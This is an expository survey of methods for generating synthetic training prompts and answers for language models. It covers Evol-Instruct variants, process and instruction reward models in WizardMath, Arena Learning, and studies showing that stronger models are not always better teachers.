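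The process reward model scores each step of a solution a to problem q. GPT-4 reads solutions that the student wrote and labels every step. The reward model then learns to predict the labels by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \left[\, y_i \log r^a_i + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-r^a_i\right) \right]$$

where L is the number of steps, y_i is 1 if GPT-4 judged step i correct and 0 otherwise, and r^a_i is the predicted score between 0 and 1.

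The solution's reward r^a is the lowest of its step scores. In one example, a farm has 30 cows and 10 sheep, and a zoo has 60 cows and 20 sheep. One solution calculates each part correctly but leaves the zoo's sheep out of the sum, and gets 100 animals instead of 120. The process reward model scored its first six steps between 0.92 and 0.97, and the three steps from the faulty sum onwards 0.11, 0.10 and 0.06. r^a is therefore 0.06, whereas the average would have been 0.66. An outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution a single score, scored it 0.89.

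GPT-4's labels contain mistakes. The developers chose one example, a muddled attempt to compute cos 120°, to show GPT-4 catching errors. One step in it defines the cosine as the opposite side over the hypotenuse, which is the sine, but GPT-4 marks that step as correct. It then points out that the definition is wrong in its comment on the next step.

### How a score for the problem can teach the student anything

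The complete reward for a solution is the product

$$r = r^q \cdot r^a$$

The student writes the solution but has no influence on the problem, so it can't change r^q. For any given problem, the average reward over the student's possible solutions is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\left[r^q \cdot r^a\right] = r^q \cdot \mathbb{E}_a\left[r^a\right]$$

and, as long as r^q is positive, the best solution is the same whatever its value. What r^q changes is how much each problem counts. A problem with a score of 0.8 pulls on the student four times as hard as one with 0.2. PPO for language models usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a higher r^q makes a given improvement worth more drift.

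WizardMath's developers credit the instruction reward model partly with correcting false positives, meaning wrong solutions that score well. It can do so only indirectly, because if the process reward model prefers a wrong solution to a right one, multiplying both scores by the same instruction reward, r^q, leaves the wrong one ahead. But such mistakes are most likely on ill-defined problems, and a low r^q reduces those problems' influence on training. Dropping these problems before training might have much the same effect, though the developers' ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, doesn't test this.

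Another weakness of the product is that it needs scores on a fixed positive scale, which the ranking loss alone doesn't provide because it depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every r^q leaves that loss unchanged but makes all problems count almost equally. Subtracting enough to make some scores negative would reward the student for bad steps.

In the ablation, both reward models helped all three students. Each cell gives the GSM8K score and then the MATH score, in percent:

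| Student | Supervised stage only | With process rewards | With both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.9 / 18.3 | 55.8 / 22.1 | 58.9 / 25.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 77.4 / 35.6 | 81.7 / 39.9 | 84.1 / 43.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 82.8 / 48.1 | 87.2 / 52.7 | 90.7 / 55.4 |

The instruction reward model raised Mistral's GSM8K score by 3.5 points, or about 46 problems. It improved results in all six comparisons, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Scoring each step also worked better than scoring whole solutions. When an outcome reward model replaced the process reward model, Mistral reached only 84.6 on GSM8K and 49.6 on MATH.

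Reinforcement learning may mostly have made the student more reliable at what it could already do. When the supervised Mistral model answered each question 256 times and only its most common answer counted, it also reached 90.7 percent on GSM8K, and it reached 57.5 percent on MATH.

### WizardMath's two results

The 70-billion-parameter WizardMath has two published GSM8K scores, 81.6 percent from August 2023 and 92.8 percent from the revised paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. On MATH, the difference is larger still. Both models started from Llama 2, which scored 56.8 and 13.5. Almost everything else about the training data changed:

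| | August 2023 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supervised stage | the original 15,000, plus 1,500 general conversations | 418,000, mostly evolved |
| Teacher | an early 70-billion-parameter WizardLM | GPT-4 |
| Labels for solution steps | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| GSM8K | 81.6 | 92.8 |
| MATH | 22.7 | 58.6 |

The August 2023 version used evolved problems only in the reinforcement-learning stage, after eight rounds of evolution had expanded 15,000 problems to 96,000. The supervised stage used the original problems with rewritten solutions. The older score is therefore weak evidence of how well a student learns from a teacher's answers to evolved problems. The difference between the scores reflects both many more problems and a much stronger teacher, so it doesn't measure an improvement in one method.

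Most of the rise seems to come from the supervised stage. The developers describe the revised model as comparable to Xwin-Math even before reinforcement learning, and the 70-billion-parameter Xwin-Math scored 90.6 percent on GSM8k and 52.8 percent on MATH. The base model also matters a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter student based on Qwen2.5-Math and trained with the revised recipe scored 77.8 percent on MATH, far above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 student.

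### Which answers anyone checked

Only the older version of WizardMath was trained on answers checked against known results. Its developers had WizardLM solve the original GSM8K and MATH problems and kept the solutions that reached the right final answer. This doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because two mistakes can cancel out. The revised version trains on a larger, harder dataset of GPT-4's solutions to evolved problems, which have no answer key. Its reinforcement learning doesn't use known answers either, because the reward r comes entirely from the two reward models.

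For code, Luo and colleagues ran programs against tests only to score their student models. They describe no step that runs the training answers, so a program that crashes could enter the data if it looked like an answer. The stopping rule helps somewhat, because a bad round should lower the development score, but it accepts or rejects nearly 20,000 pairs at once.

A finer check was already possible with CodeT, a 2022 method that *EvolveCoder* (2026) covers in its survey of earlier work. CodeT has a language model write both solutions and tests, then runs the solutions and keeps the one that does best.

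Sun and colleagues later used Evol-Instruct's prompts to generate problems and programs with three models, including DeepSeek-V3. Many of the programs failed to run or failed their unit tests. These results are for re-created data, because the original WizardCoder dataset was not publicly available, although the WizardCoder paper's abstract described it as public. But ChatGPT in 2023 was worse at programming than DeepSeek-V3, so the original answers probably contained at least as many errors.

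In Sun and colleagues' system, one model writes a solution and tests for it, a compiler runs them, and a second model reviews the result. The first model can try up to three times to repair its program. If it still fails, the second model writes a simpler version of the problem, which is a kind of downward evolution. The review is needed because a model that misunderstands a problem can write tests with the same misunderstanding, which its wrong program will then pass. Even tests that people write can be too lenient. HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per problem, and the stricter HumanEval+ raised that to 774.8.

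*ExecVerify* (2026) trains models to predict how code will behave, and runs the code to get the correct answers. Its pipeline ran about 480,000 combinations of a synthetic program and an input, and discarded 18 percent for crashes, timeouts or excessively long output. It then measured the difficulty of the remaining questions instead of asking a model to make them harder. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each one ten times, and the pipeline kept only those the model got right three times or fewer. This left about 119,000 questions, or 30 percent of those that had run properly.

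## Letting models design the evolution and select the data

WizardCoder and WizardMath each needed a new set of rewriting prompts, which researchers wrote by hand. In 2024, the same group at Microsoft gave two parts of this work to language models. In Auto Evol-Instruct, a model revises the rewriting prompt, and in Arena Learning, a model judges which examples the student should train on. Both methods are meant to produce a better student, but training a student to test every decision would take too much compute, so each relies on a measurement that takes less.

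### How Auto Evol-Instruct revises its prompt

Zeng and colleagues start from a general prompt that doesn't specify any of WizardLM's operations. For each instruction, the evolver lists ways to make it more complex, plans a combination of several, and writes a new version, which it then reviews to correct anything unreasonable. The evolver can therefore choose different changes to suit a limerick request and a physics problem, whereas WizardLM picks its operations at random.

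Another model, the optimizer, improves this prompt step by step:

1. The program draws a batch of instructions, and the evolver rewrites each one several times in succession.
2. The optimizer reads the chains of rewrites and describes what went wrong, for example that a rewrite was no more complex than its parent.
3. The optimizer revises the prompt to fix these faults, for example by adding a line that requires complexity to increase.
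4. The program repeats the diagnosis and revision m times in parallel, with random sampling, to get m candidate prompts.
5. The evolver applies each candidate to a separate development set D and answers the resulting instructions. The candidate with the lowest failure rate becomes the prompt for the next step.

The failure rate of candidate i is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in R_i} F(r)$$

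where R_i is the set of answers to the instructions that candidate i produced, and F(r) is 1 if answer r shows that the rewrite failed and 0 otherwise. The search ends when the failure rate stops falling or after a maximum number of steps. It uses only about 2,000 instructions, and the winning prompt then rewrites the whole dataset.

F is a short list of rules about wording. An answer counts as a failure if it includes "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, if it starts with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, or if it contains a phrase such as "please provide". Models typically reply this way when an instruction has turned into a statement or lost its data. The rules would catch the rewrite about red sunsets.

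### A low failure rate and a good student

Zeng and colleagues state the goal as

$$e^* = \arg\max_e Q(X_e)$$

where X_e is the dataset that prompt e produces and Q is the performance of a student trained on it. The search never computes Q. It minimizes λ, and the two can diverge in several ways.

A prompt that made the evolver return every instruction unchanged would have a failure rate close to zero, because ordinary instructions rarely get replies that count as failures, but the student would gain nothing from it. Only the wording of the prompts, including those given to the optimizer, pushes the instructions to become harder. Wrong answers don't count as failures either, so a problem with two contradictory prices for chicken passes if the model confidently uses one of them. The optimizer may detect the contradiction when it processes the rewrites, but this doesn't affect the choice between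 candidates. Some good answers do count as failures, as a well-written customer-service email could if it contains "please provide your order number".

In one experiment, the student's GSM8K score rose with the number of optimization steps up to 12, then fell quickly. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the prompt had accumulated unnecessary instructions. Increasing the number of candidates per step was safer, and going from one to nine raised the score from 62.7 to 65.0 percent.

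### What the search added

Much of the improvement over hand-written evolution came from the initial prompt, before any search. The table shows scores with GPT-3.5 as the evolver. The students trained on Alpaca's instructions for MT-Bench, Code Alpaca for HumanEval, and GSM8K's own training problems for GSM8K.

| Test | Seeds only | Hand-written evolution | Initial prompt | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
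| MT-Bench | 5.95 | 6.31 | 6.60 | 6.71 |
| GSM8K (%) | 56.9 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval (%) | 57.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 |

On MT-Bench, the initial prompt accounts for 0.29 of the 0.40 points gained over hand-written evolution. On HumanEval, the initial prompt adds about two solved problems out of 164, and the search adds about three more. The HumanEval differences are too small to rank the methods on their own, but the order is the same on all three tests.

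The main results use GPT-4 as both evolver and optimizer. Each cell gives the smaller student's score, then the larger student's. The students were Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B for chat and mathematics, and Code Llama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B for code.

| Test | Seeds only | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.88 / 7.65 | 6.80 / 7.76 | 7.51 / 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval (%) | 84.1 / 88.0 | 86.7 / 89.5 | 84.4 / 91.4 |
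| GSM8K (%) | 56.9 / 70.6 | 63.2 / 79.2 | 70.7 / 82.5 |
| HumanEval (%) | 57.9 / 72.0 | 61.6 / 73.2 | 65.9 / 77.4 |

Auto Evol-Instruct did better than hand-written evolution in seven of the eight comparisons, all except the smaller student's AlpacaEval score. The clearest gain is on GSM8K, where the smaller student solved about 100 more of the 1,319 problems. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised that student's GSM8K score by 6.3 points with the automatic method, but by only 1.8 with the hand-written prompts. A stronger model apparently makes better use of the freedom to choose how to change a problem.

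The search adds only a few thousand requests to those needed to evolve a dataset, and the same procedure works for chat, mathematics and code if the user supplies different seeds.

### Arena Learning and the prompts a student loses

*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) selects data based on the student model's weaknesses, which Auto Evol-Instruct does not use. It simulates Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In the simulation, a student called WizardLM-β and several stronger models answer the same prompt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judges the answers in pairs, scoring each from 1 to 10. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position.

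When the student loses a battle, the winner's answer becomes a training target. Prompts the student already handles well drop out. The lost battles also supply pairs of better and worse answers for two further stages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student directly on these pairs, and PPO uses a reward model trained on them.

Luo and colleagues trained the initial student on 10,000 ShareGPT conversations. They collected 276,000 prompts from public datasets, including WizardLM's, and split the prompts into nine parts. Each of three iterations used three parts (about 90,000 prompts), one for each training stage. The next round of battles then used the updated student.

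They measured progress with WizardArena, a set of 2,000 test prompts with the same judge, and expressed the results as Elo ratings. On this scale, a model with a lead of Δ points should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

| | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter student, Elo | 871 | 1214 | 1246 | 1274 |
| The same, MT-Bench | 6.41 | 7.74 | 7.98 | 8.16 |
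| Mixtral-8x22B student, Elo | 889 | 1318 | 1332 | 1349 |
| The same, MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.98 | 8.49 | 8.85 |

The first iteration produced most of the improvement. The smaller student's gain of 343 points means it should beat its previous version about 88 percent of the time. After the second iteration, it should beat the first iteration's model about 55 percent of the time.

Because Llama-3 both chose the training data and scored WizardArena, the student may have partly learned to write answers that Llama-3 scores highly. But the smaller student's average on four multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, also rose from 57.8 to 68.1 percent, so the improvement was real even if the Elo figures exaggerate it.

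Prompt selection accounted for a modest part of the improvement. In the first round of supervised training, 10,000 examples chosen by battles gave an Elo rating of 1108, compared with 1072 for 10,000 random examples and 1079 for all 30,000. Choosing examples by the number and variety of their topics, with a tagging method called INSTAG, gave 1096. The choice of opponents mattered more. A student that battled only OpenChat-3.5, a small model, reached 924. It reached 1028 against the much larger Command R+, and 1117 when three opponents also battled one another. Changing the opponents changes both the prompts on which the student loses and the answers it trains on.

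Keeping only defeats by at least 3 points also raised the rating, from 1047 to 1117, while cutting the data from 30,000 examples to 14,600.

### The release and withdrawal of WizardLM-2

The team released WizardLM-2 in three sizes on 15 April 2024, before the Arena Learning paper appeared. The model card, Microsoft's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), described the largest model as better than every existing open model and highly competitive with the leading proprietary ones. Microsoft removed the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours.

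The team apologized on X the next day. In the post, which Android Authority reproduced, it said it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", toxicity testing, and was completing the test. According to a news report reposted by Slashdot, an employee said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and tests whether it can produce violent or disturbing content. The withdrawal had little effect on access. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again.

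The Arena Learning paper credits its method with a pivotal role in building WizardLM-2, but its experiments don't reproduce the process the team used to build that model. The largest WizardLM-2 was one of the opponents for the Mixtral-8x22B student, so the student trained partly on WizardLM-2's answers.

### From choosing prompts to designing tasks

Arena Learning can only choose among existing prompts, so it cannot target a weakness that none of them tests. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026) used the student's failures to decide what kinds of task to generate next. Their system, EvoSyn, trains agents that use software tools for tasks such as changing a flight booking under an airline's rules.

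EvoSyn keeps an explicit list of factors that a task can vary in, such as the user's aim, the relevant policy and the expected outcome, along with a budget for each combination. Language models plan and write the tasks, a strong model carries them out, and a verifier discards any attempt that breaks a rule or fails. The student trains on the remaining attempts and then takes a diagnostic test in the same environment. Another model reads the results and can move the budget towards weak areas, or add a factor if the existing ones don't describe the failures.

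On CAR-Bench, a test of tool-using assistants, the first student failed mostly on tasks with many actions that change something. EvoSyn added the number of such actions as a factor and generated more tasks that had many of them. After the next round, the remaining failures were mostly on tasks that require looking up a lot of information before deciding, so EvoSyn added the number of lookups too. In a control where the model had no access to the student's failures, it proposed six new factors, but neither of these two.

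Extra rounds helped much more with this feedback. From the same first-round score of 60.7 percent, student models with feedback rose to 65.5 percent in the second round and 72.6 percent in the third, compared with 62.7 and 61.3 percent without it.

Across the four test environments, EvoSyn raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.4 to 77.8 percent, while the best competing data-generation method reached 64.5. Qwen3-8B had already scored 70.9 after the first round, before any feedback, which accounts for about half of the 13.3-point lead. The diagnostic tests came from the same environments as the final evaluation, so the results give little evidence of how well the skills transfer elsewhere.

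### Collapse over repeated rounds

Evol-Instruct uses the same ChatGPT model in every round, and the student models never write prompts for their successors. Model collapse can occur when each model generates the training data for the next. Common patterns in one model's output become more common in the next model's output, while rare ones disappear, which can lower performance.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that training on accumulated synthetic data can improve some skills while damaging others. Llama-3-8B got better at GSM8K problems involving data and money, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. An average score can hide the losses because the gains offset them.

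Their method, KITE, works against both sides of this pattern. It starts by tagging each problem with the skills it needs. From the model's right and wrong answers, a statistical model borrowed from educational testing then estimates which skills it lacks. The language model writes new questions aimed at those skills, with a change to how it samples words. If q(v) is the probability of token v and r(v) is its rank, with 1 for the likeliest token, KITE samples from

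$$q^{(\alpha)}(v) \propto q(v)\, r(v)^{\alpha}$$

When α is 0.5, for example, the weight of the tenth most likely token relative to the most likely one rises by a factor of about 3.2. This makes unusual questions more common without treating all tokens alike.

KITE then chooses which questions to keep. The model answers each one several times, and an embedding model turns the answers into points in space, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. From these points, KITE builds a matrix K of similarities between answers. W is a diagonal matrix that gives more weight to answers the model considers likely. The uncertainty score is

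$$A = \frac{WKW}{\operatorname{tr}(WKW)}, \qquad U = -\log \operatorname{tr}(A^2)$$

U ranges from 0, when all the answers mean exactly the same thing, to log m, when m equally likely answers have nothing in common. KITE keeps questions with middling scores, on the theory that the model has settled on an answer when the score is low and lacks the knowledge to answer when it is very high.

The formula for K divides the distances between answers by their own median, so doubling every distance leaves U unchanged. Ten slight rewordings of one answer could therefore score as high as ten quite different answers if the relative distances between them were the same.

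After five iterations on five small open models, KITE had the highest average on four reasoning tests every time. The gains were small:

| Student | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
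| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Every model did slightly worse with Self-Instruct's data than with the original human data alone. Llama-3-8B scored 43.2 when trained with a version of KITE that didn't target weak skills, a little below the untrained model. In a longer run, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving for nine generations, by less each time.

These results don't show that KITE would work in a fully closed loop. Every generation starts from the same base model and keeps the original human data, which already prevents a severe collapse. The models write their own questions, but an outside model, gpt-5-mini, checks and standardizes the answers.

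### Computing the answer with a program

*EvolveScaler* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not use language models to produce the answers to its tasks. The tasks are long histories in which later events correct or cancel earlier ones. For example, a household ledger might record spending of $320, $499 and $180 and then cancel the $499, so the right total is $500. Here, "evolution" refers to the changing facts, and no model rewrites an instruction.

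For each of 117 task types, people wrote a specification of the possible events, the rules and how to compute the answer. A language model turned each specification into a Python simulator. The simulator generates a random history, describes it in ordinary language, and replays the events to compute the answer. The code checks rules such as "a refund can't exceed the payment", so an impossible history stops the program instead of entering the data. The researchers accepted a simulator only if it ran correctly on several random seeds and gave the same result on replay.

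Annotators then inspected 117 random examples and found no errors. This result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.5 percent, which would still be low compared with error rates in earlier synthetic mathematics data.

The program also has a difficulty setting that controls how complex the events are and how many there are, from about 7 to 1,200. The median score of 14 models fell from 71.2 percent at the easiest level to 11.3 percent at the hardest, where the best model scored 59.3 percent.

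The simulators produced about 35,100 training examples. Training an internal Tencent model on 6,000 of them improved its scores on all eight outside benchmarks, by an average of 5.25 points. The baseline was the same model before this extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of computed answers. The main drawback is the human labour required. More than twenty people wrote the specifications, and the approach only suits tasks whose rules someone can write down.

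### Harder questions with the same answer

In *WebExplorer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made questions harder by obscuring the clues in them, while keeping the known answers unchanged. They used these questions to train agents that search the web.

A model starts from a Wikipedia entry, searches and browses related pages, and writes a question that draws on several of them. It then revises the question five times by removing obvious clues, blurring dates and names, and replacing direct references with descriptions. One question asks for the minute of the winning goal in an FA Cup final. The original named Manchester United and gave the scorer's age at death. The evolved version replaces the club's name with "a First Division giant" and omits the age, but the answer is still the 83rd minute. The question also shrinks from 111 words to 77, whereas Evol-Instruct's rewrites normally get longer.

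Claude Sonnet 4 answered 86.6 percent of the original questions correctly and 67.1 percent of the evolved ones, and its average number of tool uses rose from 7.9 to 9.9. Some of the lost accuracy may come from faults in the evolved questions. In the football example, the evolved question describes a referee who was later the winning club's chairman as someone who "guided" it to victory, which sounds like the manager. A vague question can also have more than one correct answer, but the dataset records only one.

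The process yielded about 40,000 questions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 13,000 examples of successful searches by a commercial model, then ran reinforcement learning on about 12,000 questions. The second stage needs no worked solutions because another model just compares Qwen3-8B's final answer with the known one. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, from 7.9 to 15.7 percent. The prompt used to generate the training questions included three BrowseComp questions as examples, but Qwen3-8B also improved on all six other benchmarks.

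### Training a model to write the problems

All these methods direct an existing model with prompts or programs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT 2.0*, trained a model specifically to write problems. It receives a set of concepts c, writes a rationale z that works out how to combine them, and then writes the problem x. The probability of a problem is therefore a sum over possible rationales:

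$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, c)\, p(z \mid c)$$

Training starts from 15,586 competition problems in mathematics and programming and alternates between two models. One proposes eight rationales for each existing problem and trains on the one with the highest value of

$$R = \log p(x \mid z, c) + \log p(z \mid c)$$

This favours a rationale that follows naturally from the concepts and makes the problem easy to predict. The problem writer then trains on the improved rationales. R does not measure difficulty, so the new problems are hard mainly because they imitate hard ones. Removing this alternating stage lowered a student's score on the 2025 AIME competition from 65.6 to 59.0 percent.

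The most striking results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an already strong reasoning model, which improved from 85.0 to 89.8 percent on the 2025 AIME and from 68.1 to 74.2 on a set of LiveCodeBench problems. Zhao and colleagues call this self-play, because the model learns from its own right and wrong attempts. But only 39 percent of the 11,209 training problems were synthetic, and the reference answers to the synthetic mathematics problems came from majority votes among solutions by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B.

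Published recipes for web agents still use instruction evolution. Liu and colleagues describe two other recipes from 2025, WebDancer and ASearcher, that make questions harder by adding information, much as Evol-Instruct did. Less has been published about general-purpose open models. Zhao and colleagues say synthetic prompts contributed to Qwen3 and to Moonshot's 2025 model, but note that developers disclose few details. "Synthetic prompts" also covers any prompt a model wrote, whether or not it started from a simpler one.

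## The stronger model that writes the answers

A student model is trained to reproduce answers, so the model that writes them could matter as much as the prompts. In the original Evol-Instruct, ChatGPT both evolved the prompts and wrote the answers. A good result could therefore come from the harder prompts, the answers, or both.

Three of the Wizard papers replaced the strong model with another one, but the swaps mostly changed both roles at once. Let S(e, t) be the student's score when model e evolves the prompts and model t answers them. Replacing model A with model B in both roles costs

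$$S(A,A) - S(B,B) = \big[S(A,A) - S(B,A)\big] + \big[S(B,A) - S(B,B)\big]$$

The first bracket is A's advantage as an evolver, and the second is its advantage as a teacher. Measuring them separately requires S(B, A), the score of a student trained on A's answers to B's prompts, but the swaps below don't include that case.

### Other models in ChatGPT's place

*WizardLM* replaced ChatGPT with Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-Chat, which then wrote both the prompts and the answers. The student's average over nine tests fell from 58.96 to 56.27. The student lost 4.5 points on HumanEval, 3.3 on GSM8K and 4.8 on AlpacaEval, but nothing on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

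The same paper includes an Alpaca baseline trained on ChatGPT's answers to unevolved prompts, which averaged 43.44. The student trained on prompts that Llama 2 evolved and answered averaged almost 13 points higher, and it scored 33.8 percent on GSM8K against the baseline's 8.4. In this setting, evolved prompts mattered more than having ChatGPT as the teacher. However, the evolved prompts probably also drew longer answers, which gave the student more text to learn from.

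For WizardCoder, Luo and colleagues tried three evolvers. The table gives HumanEval scores in percent, with one answer per problem.

| Evolver | StarCoder student, 15 billion parameters | Code Llama student, 34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| Code Llama | 55.5 | 70.1 |

GPT-4 solved 88.4 percent of HumanEval's 164 problems and GPT-3.5 solved 73.2 percent, but the larger student's score differed by only one problem depending on which of them evolved its training prompts. Using Code Llama as the evolver lowered that student's score by five more problems.

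In the bottom right cell, the student learned from its own model family. Code Llama-Instruct evolved the prompts, but its answers were poor, so Luo and colleagues tuned it on Code Alpaca, the seed dataset, and had the tuned version write the answers. This is the only swap in which the evolver and the teacher were different models, although they differed only by that extra training. The data still depended partly on a language model from outside the family, which had written Code Alpaca's answers.

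The student scored 70.1 percent on HumanEval, far above the 41.5 percent published for Code Llama-Instruct, the model that evolved its prompts. The student's base model scored 53.7 percent before any instruction tuning, so training probably brought out skills that were already there. Luo and colleagues don't give a score for the tuned version that wrote the answers, which may have scored higher than 41.5 percent.

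The revised version of *WizardMath* (2023) reports a test in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4 in the supervised stage. GPT-4 normally wrote both the problems and the solutions in that stage, so the swap probably changed both. The Mistral-7B student's score fell from 82.8 to 76.7 percent on GSM8K and from 48.1 to 43.5 percent on MATH. Before this training, Mistral-7B had scored 42.9 and 12.9 percent, so using the open model still produced about 85 percent of the gain achieved with GPT-4.

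### Twenty teachers for one set of prompts

Measuring the teacher's contribution alone requires keeping the prompts fixed. Xu, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington did this in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024). They took 100,000 prompts from Magpie, a dataset generated by a language model, and collected answers from 20 teacher models in seven families. The open teachers ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each teacher's answers. Each student's score was the average of its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. In both, GPT models compared the student's answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

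Larger teachers often produced worse students than smaller teachers from the same family. Gemma-2-9B beat Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405-billion-parameter version, and Qwen2.5-7B beat Qwen2.5-32B. Xu, Jiang and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox. Smaller teachers weren't always better, though, since the two best teachers overall were Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in its family.

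GPT-4 did badly as the answer writer in a separate test with one student and a mixture of human and synthetic prompts. The student averaged 5.7 percent with GPT-4's answers, 8.6 with Llama-3-70B's, 14.9 with Gemma-2-9B's and 16.2 with Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judges rated the student lower for the shorter answers that students learn to write from GPT-4. But GPT-4 also came last on the length-corrected win rate, so either the correction is incomplete or length is only part of the reason.

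The choice of teacher affected the student's score more than the choice among one teacher's answers. Gemma-2-9B answered each prompt five times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. A student trained on the best answers averaged 13.9 percent, and one trained on the worst averaged 12.0 percent.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility. A college textbook may be excellent and still be too hard for a child in primary school. They estimate how well a dataset D of answers will teach a base model with parameters θ by the compatibility-adjusted reward

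$$\text{CAR}(D,\theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta\, L(D,\theta)}$$

where r is the average score that a reward model gives the answers, L is the base model's average loss on them before training, and β, which they set to 3, controls the size of the penalty. The loss is high when the base model finds the answers improbable. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and a stronger teacher's have a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.4. The first gets a CAR of 2.5 and the second gets 2.3, so the weaker teacher is the better choice.

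CAR predicted the ranking of the teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.889 (1 would be a perfect prediction), compared with 0.871 for the best reward model alone. Most of that small improvement came from one of the five students, Qwen2.5-3B, and for Llama-3.2-3B the reward model alone did slightly better. The choice of reward model mattered much more, since the other two averaged 0.804 and 0.566. So answer quality, as scored by a good reward model, explains most of the ranking, and compatibility adds a little. The teacher's size and reputation were poor guides to the ranking.

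The study leaves mathematics and complex reasoning largely unexplored, and its scores all come from GPT judges, who may reward a teacher's style.

### Later tests of the stronger-teacher result

Answers to math problems can be checked without a judge. For *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models write long solutions to the same 5,000 problems, then trained five base models on each model's solutions. They repeated every pairing three times with new solutions. The scores below are averages over four tests, including MATH problems and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

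| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 47.6 | 22.8 |

Magistral-Small had the lowest score of the 11 teachers, yet all five students learned more from it than from GPT-OSS-120B. Across the teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's score and the student's is about 0.5 for Qwen-3-14B and only about 0.05 for Qwen-2.5-7B. This confirms the main finding of 2024 on a different kind of task and without GPT judges.

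The explanation from 2024 has held up less well. CAR penalizes high loss, which is high average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to each token. Among six sampled teachers, Magistral-Small wrote the solutions with the lowest surprisal for Qwen-2.5-7B, but that student learned more from Qwen-3-8B, whose solutions were somewhat more surprising. A student learns little from text it could almost have written itself. Qwen-2.5-7B also learned poorly from very surprising solutions, such as those of GPT-OSS-20B.

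Yang, Lai and colleagues therefore also look at a token's rank in the student's list of likely next tokens. Their measure is the rank-surprisal ratio,

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}$$

where the sums run over the tokens t_k of a solution, p(t_k) is the student's probability for each one, and a lower ratio is better. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 5 percent but ranks it second. The surprisal is 3.0 and the ratio is 0.67. A token with a probability of 0.1 percent and a rank of 50 has a ratio of 7.2. Both are unexpected, but the first is something that the student was already considering. RSR predicted how well the students would do with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

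*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) also found that neither the source model's capability nor the average likelihood the student assigned to its text explained which data helped. It proposed that some texts push the student's parameters in more useful directions than others, but it didn't measure those directions.

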